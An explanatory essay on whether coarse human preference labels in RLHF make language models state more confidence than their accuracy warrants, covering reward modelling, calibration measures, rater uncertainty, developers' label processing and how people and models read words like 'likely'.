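# Coarse Human Preference Labels and How Language Models Express Confidence

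## What are preference labels, stated confidence and calibration?

Companies that build chatbots tune their language models on human judgements. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers of the kind people pick. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Models trained this way often express more confidence than their accuracy warrants. One suspected cause is that the judgements are coarse, since a person who hesitates may tick the same box as a person who has no doubt.

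A language model asked what year the first Tour de France took place might reply "1903", "I think it was 1903, but I'm not certain", or "1903. I'm 70% sure." All three replies give the correct year, but they differ in the confidence they express. "I think" and "I'm not certain" are hedges, phrases that weaken a claim, while "70%" expresses confidence as a number.

A rater, a person who judges model answers to produce training data, compares the plain answer with the hedged one. The rater half remembers the year, has a minute for the task, and picks the plain answer because it seems a little tidier. The resulting preference label records that the plain answer was chosen and the hedged one rejected, but not that the rater was unsure of the year or how close the choice was. A label with so few categories (better or worse, perhaps with a tie) is called a coarse label.

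### How a label reaches the model

Training starts with a base model, which has learnt only to predict what comes next in a vast amount of text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how a base model and a tuned model continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B produced the right name, went on to the governor of Florida and then produced fragments of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, a fully tuned model, produced the name and the dates of office in two sentences and stopped.

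The first step is supervised tuning, in which developers collect questions with good answers and train the model to imitate those answers. Lambert estimates that OpenAI used roughly 10,000 such examples for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for later systems.

Next, the model writes two or more answers to each of many prompts, and raters compare them. Comparison is popular because people find it much easier than writing an ideal answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes a real pair from a public dataset called PRISM. Someone had asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa "as of my last update" and advised checking a recent source, since political positions change. The rater preferred the second answer, which was both more cautious and correct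 about the name, and the label alone doesn't show which quality led to the choice.

Some forms also ask how strongly the rater prefers one response over the other. Lambert reproduces a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without one. But the most common practice is to reduce these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

Developers then use the labels to train a reward model, usually a language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number, the score of an answer. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

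P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose the plain answer scores 2.0 and the hedged one 1.2. The difference is 0.8, and 1 / (1 + e^−0.8) = 0.69, so about 69 raters in 100 should pick the plain answer. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12.0 and 11.2 would give the same result. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) averaged over all pairs. For this pair, the loss is 0.37 if the rater chose the plain answer. The 69% is a prediction about raters' choices and doesn't measure how likely it is that the race began in 1903.

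Last comes the tuning itself. The model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm shifts the model towards answers with higher scores. Left alone, this process would find and exploit the reward model's mistakes, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting point:

average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model).

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, which leaves less room to increase reward.

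Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, skips the separate reward model. Liu and colleagues explain that the best possible model under the penalised objective gives each answer its probability under the starting model, multiplied by e^(reward/β) and rescaled. It follows that the difference in reward between two answers equals β times the difference in how much tuning has raised their log-probabilities. DPO substitutes this expression for the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula, which allows the language model to be trained directly on the labels.

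RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert describes a newer stage in which the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. He also notes that language models now produce many of the preference labels that people once supplied, though leading laboratories still guard their human preference data closely. Lambert says preference tuning largely shapes style, and hedging is partly a matter of style.

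### Calibration, and ten answers worked by hand

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the usual definition, which is that a fraction p of the predictions a model makes with confidence p are correct. Calibration is a property of many answers together, and it is separate from accuracy. A weak model can be better calibrated than a strong one if its confidence more closely matches how often it is right.

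The usual summary measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers group answers with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the answers. The example below uses ten invented answers, half of them correct.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
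|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 80% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 60% | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.12 |

The ECE is 0.08 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.32, which is a large error. The model is overconfident because its confidence exceeds its accuracy in every group.

Its confidence is still worth something, though. There are 25 ways to pair one of the five right answers with one of the five wrong ones. If a tie counts as half, the right answer has the higher confidence in 19.5 of them, or 78%. Researchers call this figure AUROC, and 50% is what coin tosses would achieve. Now imagine a model that attaches "50%" to all ten answers. Its ECE is zero, since half of the answers are right, and its AUROC is exactly 50%. It has perfect calibration and gives a reader no help in deciding which answers to check. (Proper scoring rules, which reward a forecaster most, on average, for the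 honest probability, do not have this loophole.)

### Whose confidence, and read from where?

Both measures need a confidence figure for each answer, and the two main sources are token probability and stated confidence. Token probability is the probability that a model internally assigns to the next piece of text. Multiplying these probabilities across an answer, usually with a correction for length, gives a figure for the whole answer. Stated confidence is what the model expresses in the answer itself, in words or as a number. Users normally see only the text of the answer, not the token probabilities.

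A model's stated confidence and its token probability can differ widely, and token probability also depends on the preceding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) asked five open models for a best guess and the probability that it was correct, on four sets of questions. They then measured the token probability of each answer after different preceding texts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. By the lower measure, the models were underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, but by the higher one they were overconfident in all 20. The claim that tuning made a model overconfident is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which kind of confidence was measured and, for token probability, after which text.

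Researchers can also look for evidence inside a model by treating its internal activity as a long list of numbers and searching for directions that track some property. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the direction tracking whether an answer is correct is almost at right angles to the direction tracking stated confidence (cosine similarity below 0.04). A model may therefore have usable information about its own errors that never appears in its wording. If so, overconfident wording after RLHF does not necessarily mean that the tuning destroyed any knowledge.

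Hedges such as "I think it was 1903" are also a problem because they contain no number, but researchers can ask readers to estimate one. For *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), ten native speakers of each language used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how likely a model seemed to think its answer was correct, based only on its phrasing.

### Four kinds of uncertainty in one choice

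Four separate quantities are relevant to the rater's choice of the plain answer, and discussions of coarse labels often conflate them. They are how sure the rater is of the choice, how much better the rater finds the chosen answer (preference strength), how much other raters would agree, and how much confidence the chosen answer expresses.

How sure a rater is of a preference is different from how strong the preference is. A rater can be certain that one answer is slightly better, for example because it has one fewer typo. A bare choice shows neither certainty nor strength. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the point about strength with someone who picks apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. These choices don't show which preference is stronger. Still, certainty and strength are related. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated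 some of their comparisons after three days. They chose the same side again 73.9% of the time when they had first called an answer "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". These figures are rough because they come from only 75 comparisons.

Agreement among raters is also a poor measure of how sure any one of them is, because votes can split evenly even when no rater has doubts. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several raters had judged each pair of answers. Raters' preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in the first dataset and 24% in the second, mostly because of differences in taste, such as how long an answer should be, or because the prompt was vague. On 11% of all pairs in the first dataset and 15% in the second, some raters significantly preferred one answer while others significantly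 preferred the other.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested whether strong judgements from some raters predicted the direction of a held-out judgement from another rater. The researchers concluded that strength labels carry some information about whether raters agree, but that the test did not establish that the labels work as calibrated confidence, or even that the steps on the scale are equally large.

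Confidence in the answer itself is about the world, such as whether the race started in 1903. The RLHF procedure does not tie this confidence to how sure the rater is of their preference. A rater who is 55% sure that the plain answer is better does not necessarily think there is a 55% chance that the race started in 1903. They may know the year and be torn about tone. A coarse label can discard information relevant to calibration only when the rater hesitates because of doubt about the facts, and the loss can affect the model's wording only if the answers being compared express different levels of confidence. Any argument that coarse labels make models overconfident has to connect the rater's confidence in the preference to confidence in the answer.

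### The hypothesis in two forms

The overconfidence form of the hypothesis is that coarse labels push a model's confidence above its accuracy, because training treats a hesitant choice the same as a certain one. The flattening form is that a model trained on a few categories ends up expressing only a few levels of confidence, whether those levels are high or low on average. A model could have either fault without the other. If it says "50%" for every answer and is right half the time, it is flat but calibrated. A model could also use the whole scale and still state confidence fifteen points too high at nearly every level.

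The cleanest test for overconfidence would be to record the same raters' judgements of the same pairs both as bare choices and as soft labels (probabilities between 0 and 1), then train two otherwise identical models, one on each set of labels. The hypothesis gains support if stated confidence exceeds accuracy by more in the model trained on bare choices. It loses support if the two models are equally overconfident, or if training on bare choices doesn't cause overconfidence once the raters have stopped favouring confident wording.

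The main rival explanation is that raters may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. This possibility limits what a simple comparison of models before and after RLHF can prove. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions. The ratings were spread out before preference tuning and bunched near the top afterwards, which looks like both overconfidence and flattening. But Leng and colleagues also attached random confidence scores to finished answers, and the reward models they tested favoured the copy of an answer with the high score, whether the answer was good or bad. Such a bias would produce the same bunching however finely the raters had recorded their judgements.

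A test of whether coarse labels flatten a model's confidence has to measure how many distinct confidence levels the model uses and how well those levels separate right answers from wrong ones. ECE alone is not enough, because a model that always says "50%" has a perfect ECE if it is right half the time. If finer labels lead to more levels, and the extra levels improve AUROC, that is evidence that coarse labels cause flattening. If base models already use only a few round numbers before any rater has seen their answers, or if models trained on graded labels settle on the same few, coarse labels are probably not the cause.

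## How much of a rater's uncertainty reaches the training data?

Raters may not experience all of their doubt as a matter of degree. More of it is lost when they fill in the form, and more again when the developer turns completed forms into training data. These later losses are easier to document because some developers have published their forms and processing rules. How uncertain the raters felt is harder to establish, because the scale people use to report their confidence also affects what they report.

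Some raters have no doubt to record because they never check the facts. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told its raters that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The raters often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work. A rater who assumes an address works feels no doubt about it, so even a very fine rating scale would record none.

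### Confidence inferred from a second decision

Most studies of confidence ask people to rate it, which makes it hard to tell whether steps in the ratings come from the scale or from the confidence itself. Lisi, Mongillo and colleagues (2020), in *Discrete confidence levels revealed by sequential decisions*, avoided ratings. Their participants made two decisions, and the correct answer to the second depended on whether the first had been correct. Participants therefore had to use their confidence in the first decision to do well on the second.

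Suppose the correct second answer is "right" if the first decision was correct and "left" if it was wrong. A participant who is 90% sure of the first decision starts with 9 to 1 odds on "right", and should answer "left" only if the new evidence favours "left" by more than 9 to 1. The threshold is 3 to 1 for a participant who is 75% sure, and 1.5 to 1 for one who is 60% sure. An ideal participant's threshold would change with every small change in confidence. If a participant's confidence had only two levels, we could detect only two thresholds in their second decisions.

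The participants used their confidence to improve their second decisions, but they fell short of the ideal strategy. A model with a few discrete levels of confidence explained their behaviour better. *A compressed representation of confidence guides choices in sequential decisions* reports that one bit of information (high or low confidence) was enough to account for how participants used their confidence.

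A choice between answers A and B can't record even one bit of confidence, because the choice itself takes up the only bit available. Recording whether the rater's confidence was high or low takes a second bit, so the form needs at least four options: A with high confidence, A with low confidence, and the same two for B. If raters are as limited as Lisi's participants, most of the detail in a hundred-point scale would be wasted, but they would still need more than two options.

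Lisi and colleagues studied perceptual decisions based on brief impressions. A rater comparing two answers about tax law can reread them, look things up and weigh reasons, and so may form finer grades of confidence than a quick impression allows.

### What finer grades are worth

Forecasters have that kind of time, and their grades are informative. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues analysed 888,328 forecasts from a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. The 1,832 volunteers gave percentages in answer to 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of a wider category and calculated how much less accurate the forecasts became. With two categories, for instance, every forecast above 50% became 75% and every one below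 became 25%.

The table gives the median increase in error across questions. Error here is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule that averages the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). The seven categories, from "remote" to "almost certain", come from 2015 US intelligence guidelines. The three-category and two-category scales each divide the probability range into equal parts.

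| Forecasters | Seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.9% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.6% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.9% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Superforecasters, the top 2% of performers each year, lost by far the most. Untrained people working alone lost much less, and they are probably more like ordinary raters. Adding a middle category to a two-way scale cut the untrained forecasters' loss from 9.9% to 3.6%, and using seven categories nearly eliminated it. If raters resemble these forecasters, the first few extra options would provide most of the benefit of a finer scale.

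The positions of the categories matter as well as their number. The intelligence guidelines use narrow categories at the ends of the scale. For example, "almost certain" means 95% to 99%. When Friedman and colleagues used seven categories of equal width instead, the superforecasters' median loss rose from 1.7% to 10.2%.

The number assigned to each category also matters. Take an event with a true chance of 60%. A forecast of 60% has an expected Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Rounding the forecast to 75% raises the expected score only to 0.26, but rounding it to 100% raises it to 0.40. Most of that increase comes from treating "more likely than not" as certain. The study measured the milder kind of rounding, so its figures for two categories would understate the error from treating every "better" as certain.

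Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many categories each forecaster could use, by finding the smallest number at which rounding did no detectable harm. Superforecasters averaged 11.3 categories. One of the study's regressions implies about 3.6 for a man of average age and accuracy who was not a superforecaster, which is close to the few levels that Lisi and colleagues inferred. These estimates partly reflect how many forecasts each person made, because harm is harder to detect with fewer forecasts.

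These results come with two other cautions. Everyone in the tournament answered in percentages, so the study did not compare people who used numbers with people who used words. The forecasters also chose to take part and could revise their forecasts as news came in, whereas a rater may have only a minute per pair.

A graded judgement is not necessarily a sign of doubt, however. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) took 30 items from each of nine AI tests that give each item a single "correct" label. They asked 117 people to answer on sliders from 0 to 100, then rate their confidence in each answer on a separate scale. On a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive, participants gave an average rating of 69.4 to the sentence "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art", which the test labels "unsupportive".

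Many ratings fell in the middle of the sliders, and participants were often highly confident in them. Someone can be sure, for example, that a remark is mildly supportive. On other items, including some that asked whether a text was ironic, ratings clustered at both ends of the scale, and participants at each end were confident even though they disagreed with those at the other.

A preference label such as "slightly better" can likewise reflect either the strength of a rater's preference or the rater's certainty about it, and a single slider cannot distinguish the two, however many points it has. Ying and colleagues could distinguish them only because they asked two questions.

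### From a belief to an answer on a form

People don't use all the options on a fine scale. The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, asks respondents for the percent chance of various events. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, examined the answers from 2002 to 2014, an average of about 107 per person. The answers cluster at multiples of 5 and 10. When people gave their chance of living to 75, only 1.4% of the responses didn't end in 0 or 5. These respondents used a 101-point scale much like one with 21 points or fewer.

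About half of respondents rounded less near 0 and 100 than in the middle of the scale. Such a person might distinguish 1% from 3% but never 41% from 43%. About 5% did the reverse. Respondents also used 25 and 75 more often than other numbers ending in 5. These habits were fairly stable, with about 80% of people staying in the same category of rounding or moving to a neighbouring one from one wave of the survey to the next.

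Giustinelli and colleagues treat each answer as a range whose width depends on how the person rounds. A "30" from someone who rounds to the nearest 10 could mean anything from 25 to 35, while a "50" from someone who only ever says 0, 50 or 100 could mean anything from 25 to 75. A third of the answers about whether the stock market would rise over the next year were exactly 50, and earlier researchers had suggested that some people use 50 to mean "I don't know".

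Precise probabilities near the ends of the scale don't always reflect knowledge. In the forecasting tournament, rounding forecasts below about 14% or above about 86% to the middle of their category (from 2% to 7%, for example) slightly improved accuracy at the median across all forecasters, though it made superforecasters much less accurate.

*Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) allows a more direct comparison of coarse and fine answers. It uses a collection of bird photographs in which annotators had described features such as wing colour and beak shape, and had marked each description "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". The systems it studies first identify such features and then name the species. If a person corrects a feature, the system recalculates its answer.

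To enter a "probably" into such a system, someone has to decide what probability it stands for. Collins and colleagues tried several values, and the accuracy of the species predictions changed with the value, sometimes dramatically. This was partly because the systems had been trained only on features marked as certainly present or absent. But the original annotators had not recorded what they meant by "probably", so the right value could not be determined from the labels alone.

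The word "probably" also didn't show what the annotator was unsure about. Someone who marks a beak shape "probably" may be certain it isn't rounded but unable to choose between two pointed shapes, or may have no idea at all. Spreading the doubt over every shape when it concerned only two made the corrections much less useful. A rater who ticks "unsure" on a pair of chatbot answers creates a similar problem, because the tick doesn't show whether the doubt was about a date or the tone.

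Collins and colleagues then recruited 89 people to describe 28 features of each of two birds, which gave 4,984 annotations. Participants picked the options they found plausible and dragged bars to show how likely each one was. Their answers contained much more detail than the three words had, and most participants were reasonably well calibrated. That result somewhat overstates their skill, because they could easily score well by giving zero to rare options such as purple plumage.

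On average, participants set low probabilities too low and high ones too high, and their most common values were 0 and 100. Collins and colleagues suggest that people ignored some options to save effort, and rounded up to 100 when one option seemed very likely. The form probably contributed, since any option a participant didn't select counted as zero. Overconfidence can therefore enter the data even when the form lets people express any degree of doubt. The reference answers were averages of the original annotations for each species, so some of the apparent error may reflect what a particular photograph showed.

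The fuller answers were not necessarily more useful. The bird-naming systems did not handle them well, and some of the corrections changed correct predictions to wrong ones. Fuller answers also take annotators substantially more time to give.

### What developers collected and what they used

Christiano, Leike and colleagues had raters compare short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, not text, in an early and influential version of the method. As Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe, raters could prefer either clip, call them equally good, or say that they were unable to compare them. The researchers threw out the incomparable pairs and kept the ties, each as an even split between the two clips. If P is the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first clip, the loss for a tie is

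−½ log P − ½ log(1 − P),

which is lowest when P is one half. A tie therefore teaches the reward model to give the two clips equal scores.

They also allowed for careless answers by assuming that raters respond at random 10% of the time. The predicted chance then becomes 0.9 × (the Bradley–Terry probability) + 0.05, which always lies between 5% and 95%. Suppose the reward model scores one clip 10 points above another and the rater picks the lower one. The usual loss is about 10, but with this allowance it is about 3, so a single mistake has less effect on training. But the allowance is the same for every pair, so it doesn't show which choices a rater found hard.

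For InstructGPT, OpenAI's raters scored each answer from 1 to 7 and then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. The form encouraged ties between answers of similar quality, but *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the developers dropped ties before training the reward model. They split each ranking into pairs, so nine answers without ties gave 36 comparisons. The loss used only which answer in each pair ranked higher, not the scores from 1 to 7 or how far apart the two answers were in the ranking.

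Anthropic's form let raters show how strongly they preferred an answer, but Bai and colleagues left out every comparison with the weakest available strength and treated the rest as "binary and of equal weight". Meta's *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes four degrees of preference and a training loss that pushes the two answers' scores further apart when the preference is stronger. For Llama 3, Meta still collected four degrees but, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), trained only on pairs in which the rater had found the chosen answer "significantly better" or "better".

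| Data | What raters could record | What training used |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Either clip, equally good, or unable to compare | Choices, and ties as an even split; incomparable pairs dropped |
| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues), 2022 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers with ties, and a score from 1 to 7 for each | Which answer in each pair ranked higher; ties dropped |
| Anthropic (Bai and colleagues), 2022 | A choice and its strength | Choices with equal weight; weakest strength dropped |
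| Llama 2 (Touvron and colleagues), 2023 | A choice in one of four degrees, the lowest being "negligibly better / unsure" | Choices, with a margin that grew with the degree |
| Llama 3 (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*), 2024 | A choice in one of four degrees, from "marginally" to "significantly" better | Choices from the top two degrees, treated alike; the rest dropped |

In three of the five cases, raters supplied a degree of preference or a score, but training used it only to decide which pairs to keep. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) criticise this practice in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. They argue that dropping ties and weak preferences wastes comparisons that raters have already made, and that merging "better" with "slightly better" loses information about the comparisons that remain. Llama 3's processing dropped pairs rated at the bottom two degrees and merged the top two degrees.

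To illustrate the combined effect, suppose raters use the Llama 3 form to compare 100 pairs and mark 20 "significantly better", 30 "better", 30 "slightly better" and 20 "marginally better". Only the 50 pairs in the top two categories reach training, and their labels no longer distinguish "significantly better" from "better". The form's eight possible answers (four degrees in either direction) can record up to three bits per pair, but each training label holds only one.

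Developers had a reason to do this, since raters are less likely to repeat a weak preference when asked again. The evidence on whether finer labels train better models is mixed enough to need its own discussion.

The filtering also complicates the overconfidence hypothesis, which depends on hesitant and certain choices counting equally in training. At Anthropic and Meta, many of the most hesitant choices may never have reached training. On the Llama 3 form, the rater in the Tour de France example would probably tick "marginally better", and Meta would discard the pair. Pairs that differ only in their hedging could therefore be rarer in the training data than among the pairs raters compared, at least when raters don't feel strongly about hedges.

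But these filters select pairs by how strongly the rater preferred one answer, not by how sure the rater was. They remove a pair if the rater was certain that one answer was marginally better, but keep it if the rater half guessed that one was "better". The label doesn't distinguish that guess from a confident judgment.

Llama 2's lowest degree of preference, "negligibly better / unsure", covers both a rater who has studied two answers and found them almost equal and one who can't tell which of two very different answers is right. OpenAI's instructions for its final evaluations of InstructGPT also combined these two cases. When two answers were untruthful or harmful in different ways, raters had to judge which was more likely to hurt a user, and mark a tie if this wasn't clear. The form that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 is the only one in the table that separates "equally good"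 from "unable to compare", but comparisons marked "unable to compare" never reached the reward model.

Some uncertainty still reaches the training data because hesitant raters are inconsistent. If many raters are torn over similar pairs, some will choose one way and some the other. A single label doesn't record this split, but thousands of labels on similar pairs can show how close the choice was. OpenAI's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally contested, that rate would mean about 84% of raters favoured one answer and 16% the other, since 0.84² + 0.16² is roughly 0.73.

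Reward models can pick up raters' uncertainty even from binary labels. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated in predicting raters' choices. The weakest preferences had been filtered out of both the training and test pairs, so the result doesn't cover them.

### Who labels in 2025 and 2026

Leading laboratories publish little about their current labelling, but one open project shows how language models can take over the raters' work. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave models its human annotators' guideline without the sentences about consulting language models. For models that couldn't browse, it also removed the sentences about searching the web. Each request included up to eight already labelled pairs as examples. The labelling models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o4-mini and open models such as DeepSeek-V3.1.

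The requests also described each pair's task category and how objective and controversial the task was. This information lets a labeller treat a dispute about taste differently from a question with a right answer. None of the human forms in the table made that distinction explicit.

Coarse labels are harder to justify when the labeller is a language model. A person has to think longer to give a probability than to make a choice, and tends to round the probability anyway. A model already assigns token probabilities to "A" and "B" when it picks one, so a developer with access to them can store a soft label with almost no extra work. That label would reflect the labelling model's uncertainty, including any miscalibration, rather than a human rater's.

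## What do people and models understand by words such as "likely"?

Raters also have to interpret the words that chatbots usually use to express doubt. A rater has to decide how much confidence "probably" expresses before judging whether "it was probably 1903" shows the right amount.

Psychologists call words and phrases such as "likely" verbal probabilities. To study them, researchers show people a phrase, alone or in a sentence, and ask what percentage it stands for. Some also ask for the lowest and highest percentage it could mean. The average answer shows how people usually read the phrase, and the spread of answers shows how much readers differ.

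*The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) combined 21 studies from 1967 to 2018 and averaged the probabilities people assigned to 35 phrases. The average was 7% for "impossible", 50% for "perhaps", 62% for "reasonably possible" and 95% for "definite". A few high answers are enough to pull the average for "impossible" above zero, because nobody can answer below zero to offset them.

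In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) asked about 800 members of the public what "likely" and "unlikely" meant to them without any context. Their best estimates averaged 75% for "likely" and 22% for "unlikely".

Vogel and colleagues warn that for 29 of the 35 phrases, the averages differed between the studies they combined by more than chance would explain. Some studies presented the phrases in a medical or financial context, while others gave no context. About half surveyed students, and only one surveyed patients. An average from this literature roughly indicates what a phrase means to a group, but it is a poor guide to how one reader will understand it.

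### Why one phrase has no single number

People differ widely in how they read the same phrase. Vogel and colleagues cite a study in which estimates for "likely" ran from 50% to 95%. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and language models communicate doubt, gives a wider range for "possible", from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Answers for "possible" also tend to form two groups, one near zero and one near 50%, presumably because some people take the word to mean that an event can't be ruled out, and others that it might well happen.

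However, each person is fairly consistent, and people largely agree on how to rank phrases from least to most likely. In one study, British, Greek and Malaysian participants ranked 23 phrases in much the same order but assigned them quite different probabilities. Most people don't realise how much others' interpretations vary, so a speaker who uses "likely" to mean 60% has little reason to suspect that the listener took it to mean 90%.

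People also read a phrase as a higher probability when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one. For example, they take "a slight chance of snow" to mean a higher probability in January than in May.

People also interpret these words differently depending on how bad the outcome would be. Ulmer and colleagues describe a study in which people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. Speakers tend to soften bad news, and listeners correct for it. Speakers also hedge more when they talk to someone of higher status. A rater could therefore read a chatbot's "I think" as politeness rather than doubt.

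Phrases also differ in whether they draw attention to an event happening or to it not happening. "Some possibility" does the first and "quite uncertain" does the second, even when people give both phrases the same number. In an experiment that Wintle and colleagues recount, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it was described as having "some possibility" of working as when its effect was described as "quite uncertain". A University of Tokyo press release from November 2026, *What's the chance of that?*, likewise reports that ambiguous positive or negative terms can influence people's decisions.

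Speakers tend to prefer words to numbers for expressing uncertainty, even though words are easily misread. Words take less effort and don't claim a precision that the speaker lacks. Listeners, who have to act on what they hear, tend to prefer numbers. According to Ulmer and colleagues, speakers in medicine and intelligence analysis also lean towards numbers, especially when a misunderstanding would have serious consequences. Chatbots favour words, perhaps partly because they learn mostly from text that people wrote as speakers.

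### What fixed scales achieve

Some organisations try to solve the problem by assigning each word a range of probabilities. For example, the US intelligence guidelines from which Friedman and colleagues took their seven categories define "likely" as 55% to 80%. Such a scale preserves most of a forecast's accuracy only if readers know the ranges.

Wintle and colleagues tested whether readers interpret probability phrases the way an official table defines them. They showed 924 people eight sentences from real intelligence reports and asked for their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writer had in mind. One group got no guidance. Another could click a link to the table, a third could hover over the phrase to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets after the phrase.

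The main measure was the overlap between a reader's range and the official one. Suppose the official range for "very unlikely" is 5% to 20% and a reader answers 1% to 15%. The two ranges share 10 points (from 5 to 15) and together cover 19 (from 1 to 20), so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%.

| Guidance | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
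| Range shown on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The overlap figures are somewhat harsh because the measure penalises precise readers. Someone who reads "likely" as 60% to 70% is entirely inside the official range but scores only 40%. The share of best estimates inside the range doesn't have this flaw and ranks the four groups in the same order.

A separate table helped little, mainly because people didn't look at it. Only 47% of the group with the link clicked it, and those who did clicked for an average of two sentences out of eight. If a developer defines "likely" in a long set of rater instructions, raters will probably overlook the definition too. The brackets worked much better, but they showed readers a number every time, so readers had less need to interpret the word.

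Negative phrases caused more confusion than positive ones. The standard deviation of best estimates was about 21 points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely".

### How models read these words

A model needs two separate skills to handle verbal probabilities: attaching a sensible number to a phrase it reads, and choosing the right phrase for its own answers.

Language models have become much better at understanding probability words. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) reports that these words had very little influence on GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two early models, until the researchers trained them on the task.

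Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested 19 newer models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model ten times what probability each of 11 phrases stands for, and compared the answers with human averages from 20 earlier studies. On average, the models put the phrases in the same order as people. The models also agreed closely with people on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

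Elsewhere the models' numbers were generally higher than people's. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. The models' numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" were also closer to exact opposites. If the two words were exact opposites, their averages would add up to 100%. The human averages add up to 85% and the models' to about 96%.

*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024, published in npj Complexity in 2026) compares the probabilities that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 123 people assign to 17 phrases. GPT-4's numbers were statistically indistinguishable from people's for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even", but the models diverged from people on other phrases. USC Viterbi's *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026) summarises this research under a headline that says chatbots mean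 80% by "likely" while people hear 65%.

The studies agree more on the direction of that gap than on its size, which depends on which people we ask. Wintle's participants put "likely" at 75%, which would shrink the difference from 15 points to 5.

If a model uses "likely" to convey 80% and a reader takes it to mean 65%, the reader will think the model less sure than it is. This kind of mismatch therefore can't explain why models sound too confident. A mismatch over negative words can still mislead in the other direction. For example, a patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" may infer a lower risk than the model uses the word to convey.

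Context also distorts models' readings. Petridis and colleagues describe earlier work in which models gave the same phrase a higher number when it was attached to a statement the model treated as true. People showed much less of this bias. A model that labels answers in place of a human rater might therefore read "probably" as stronger in an answer it agrees with.

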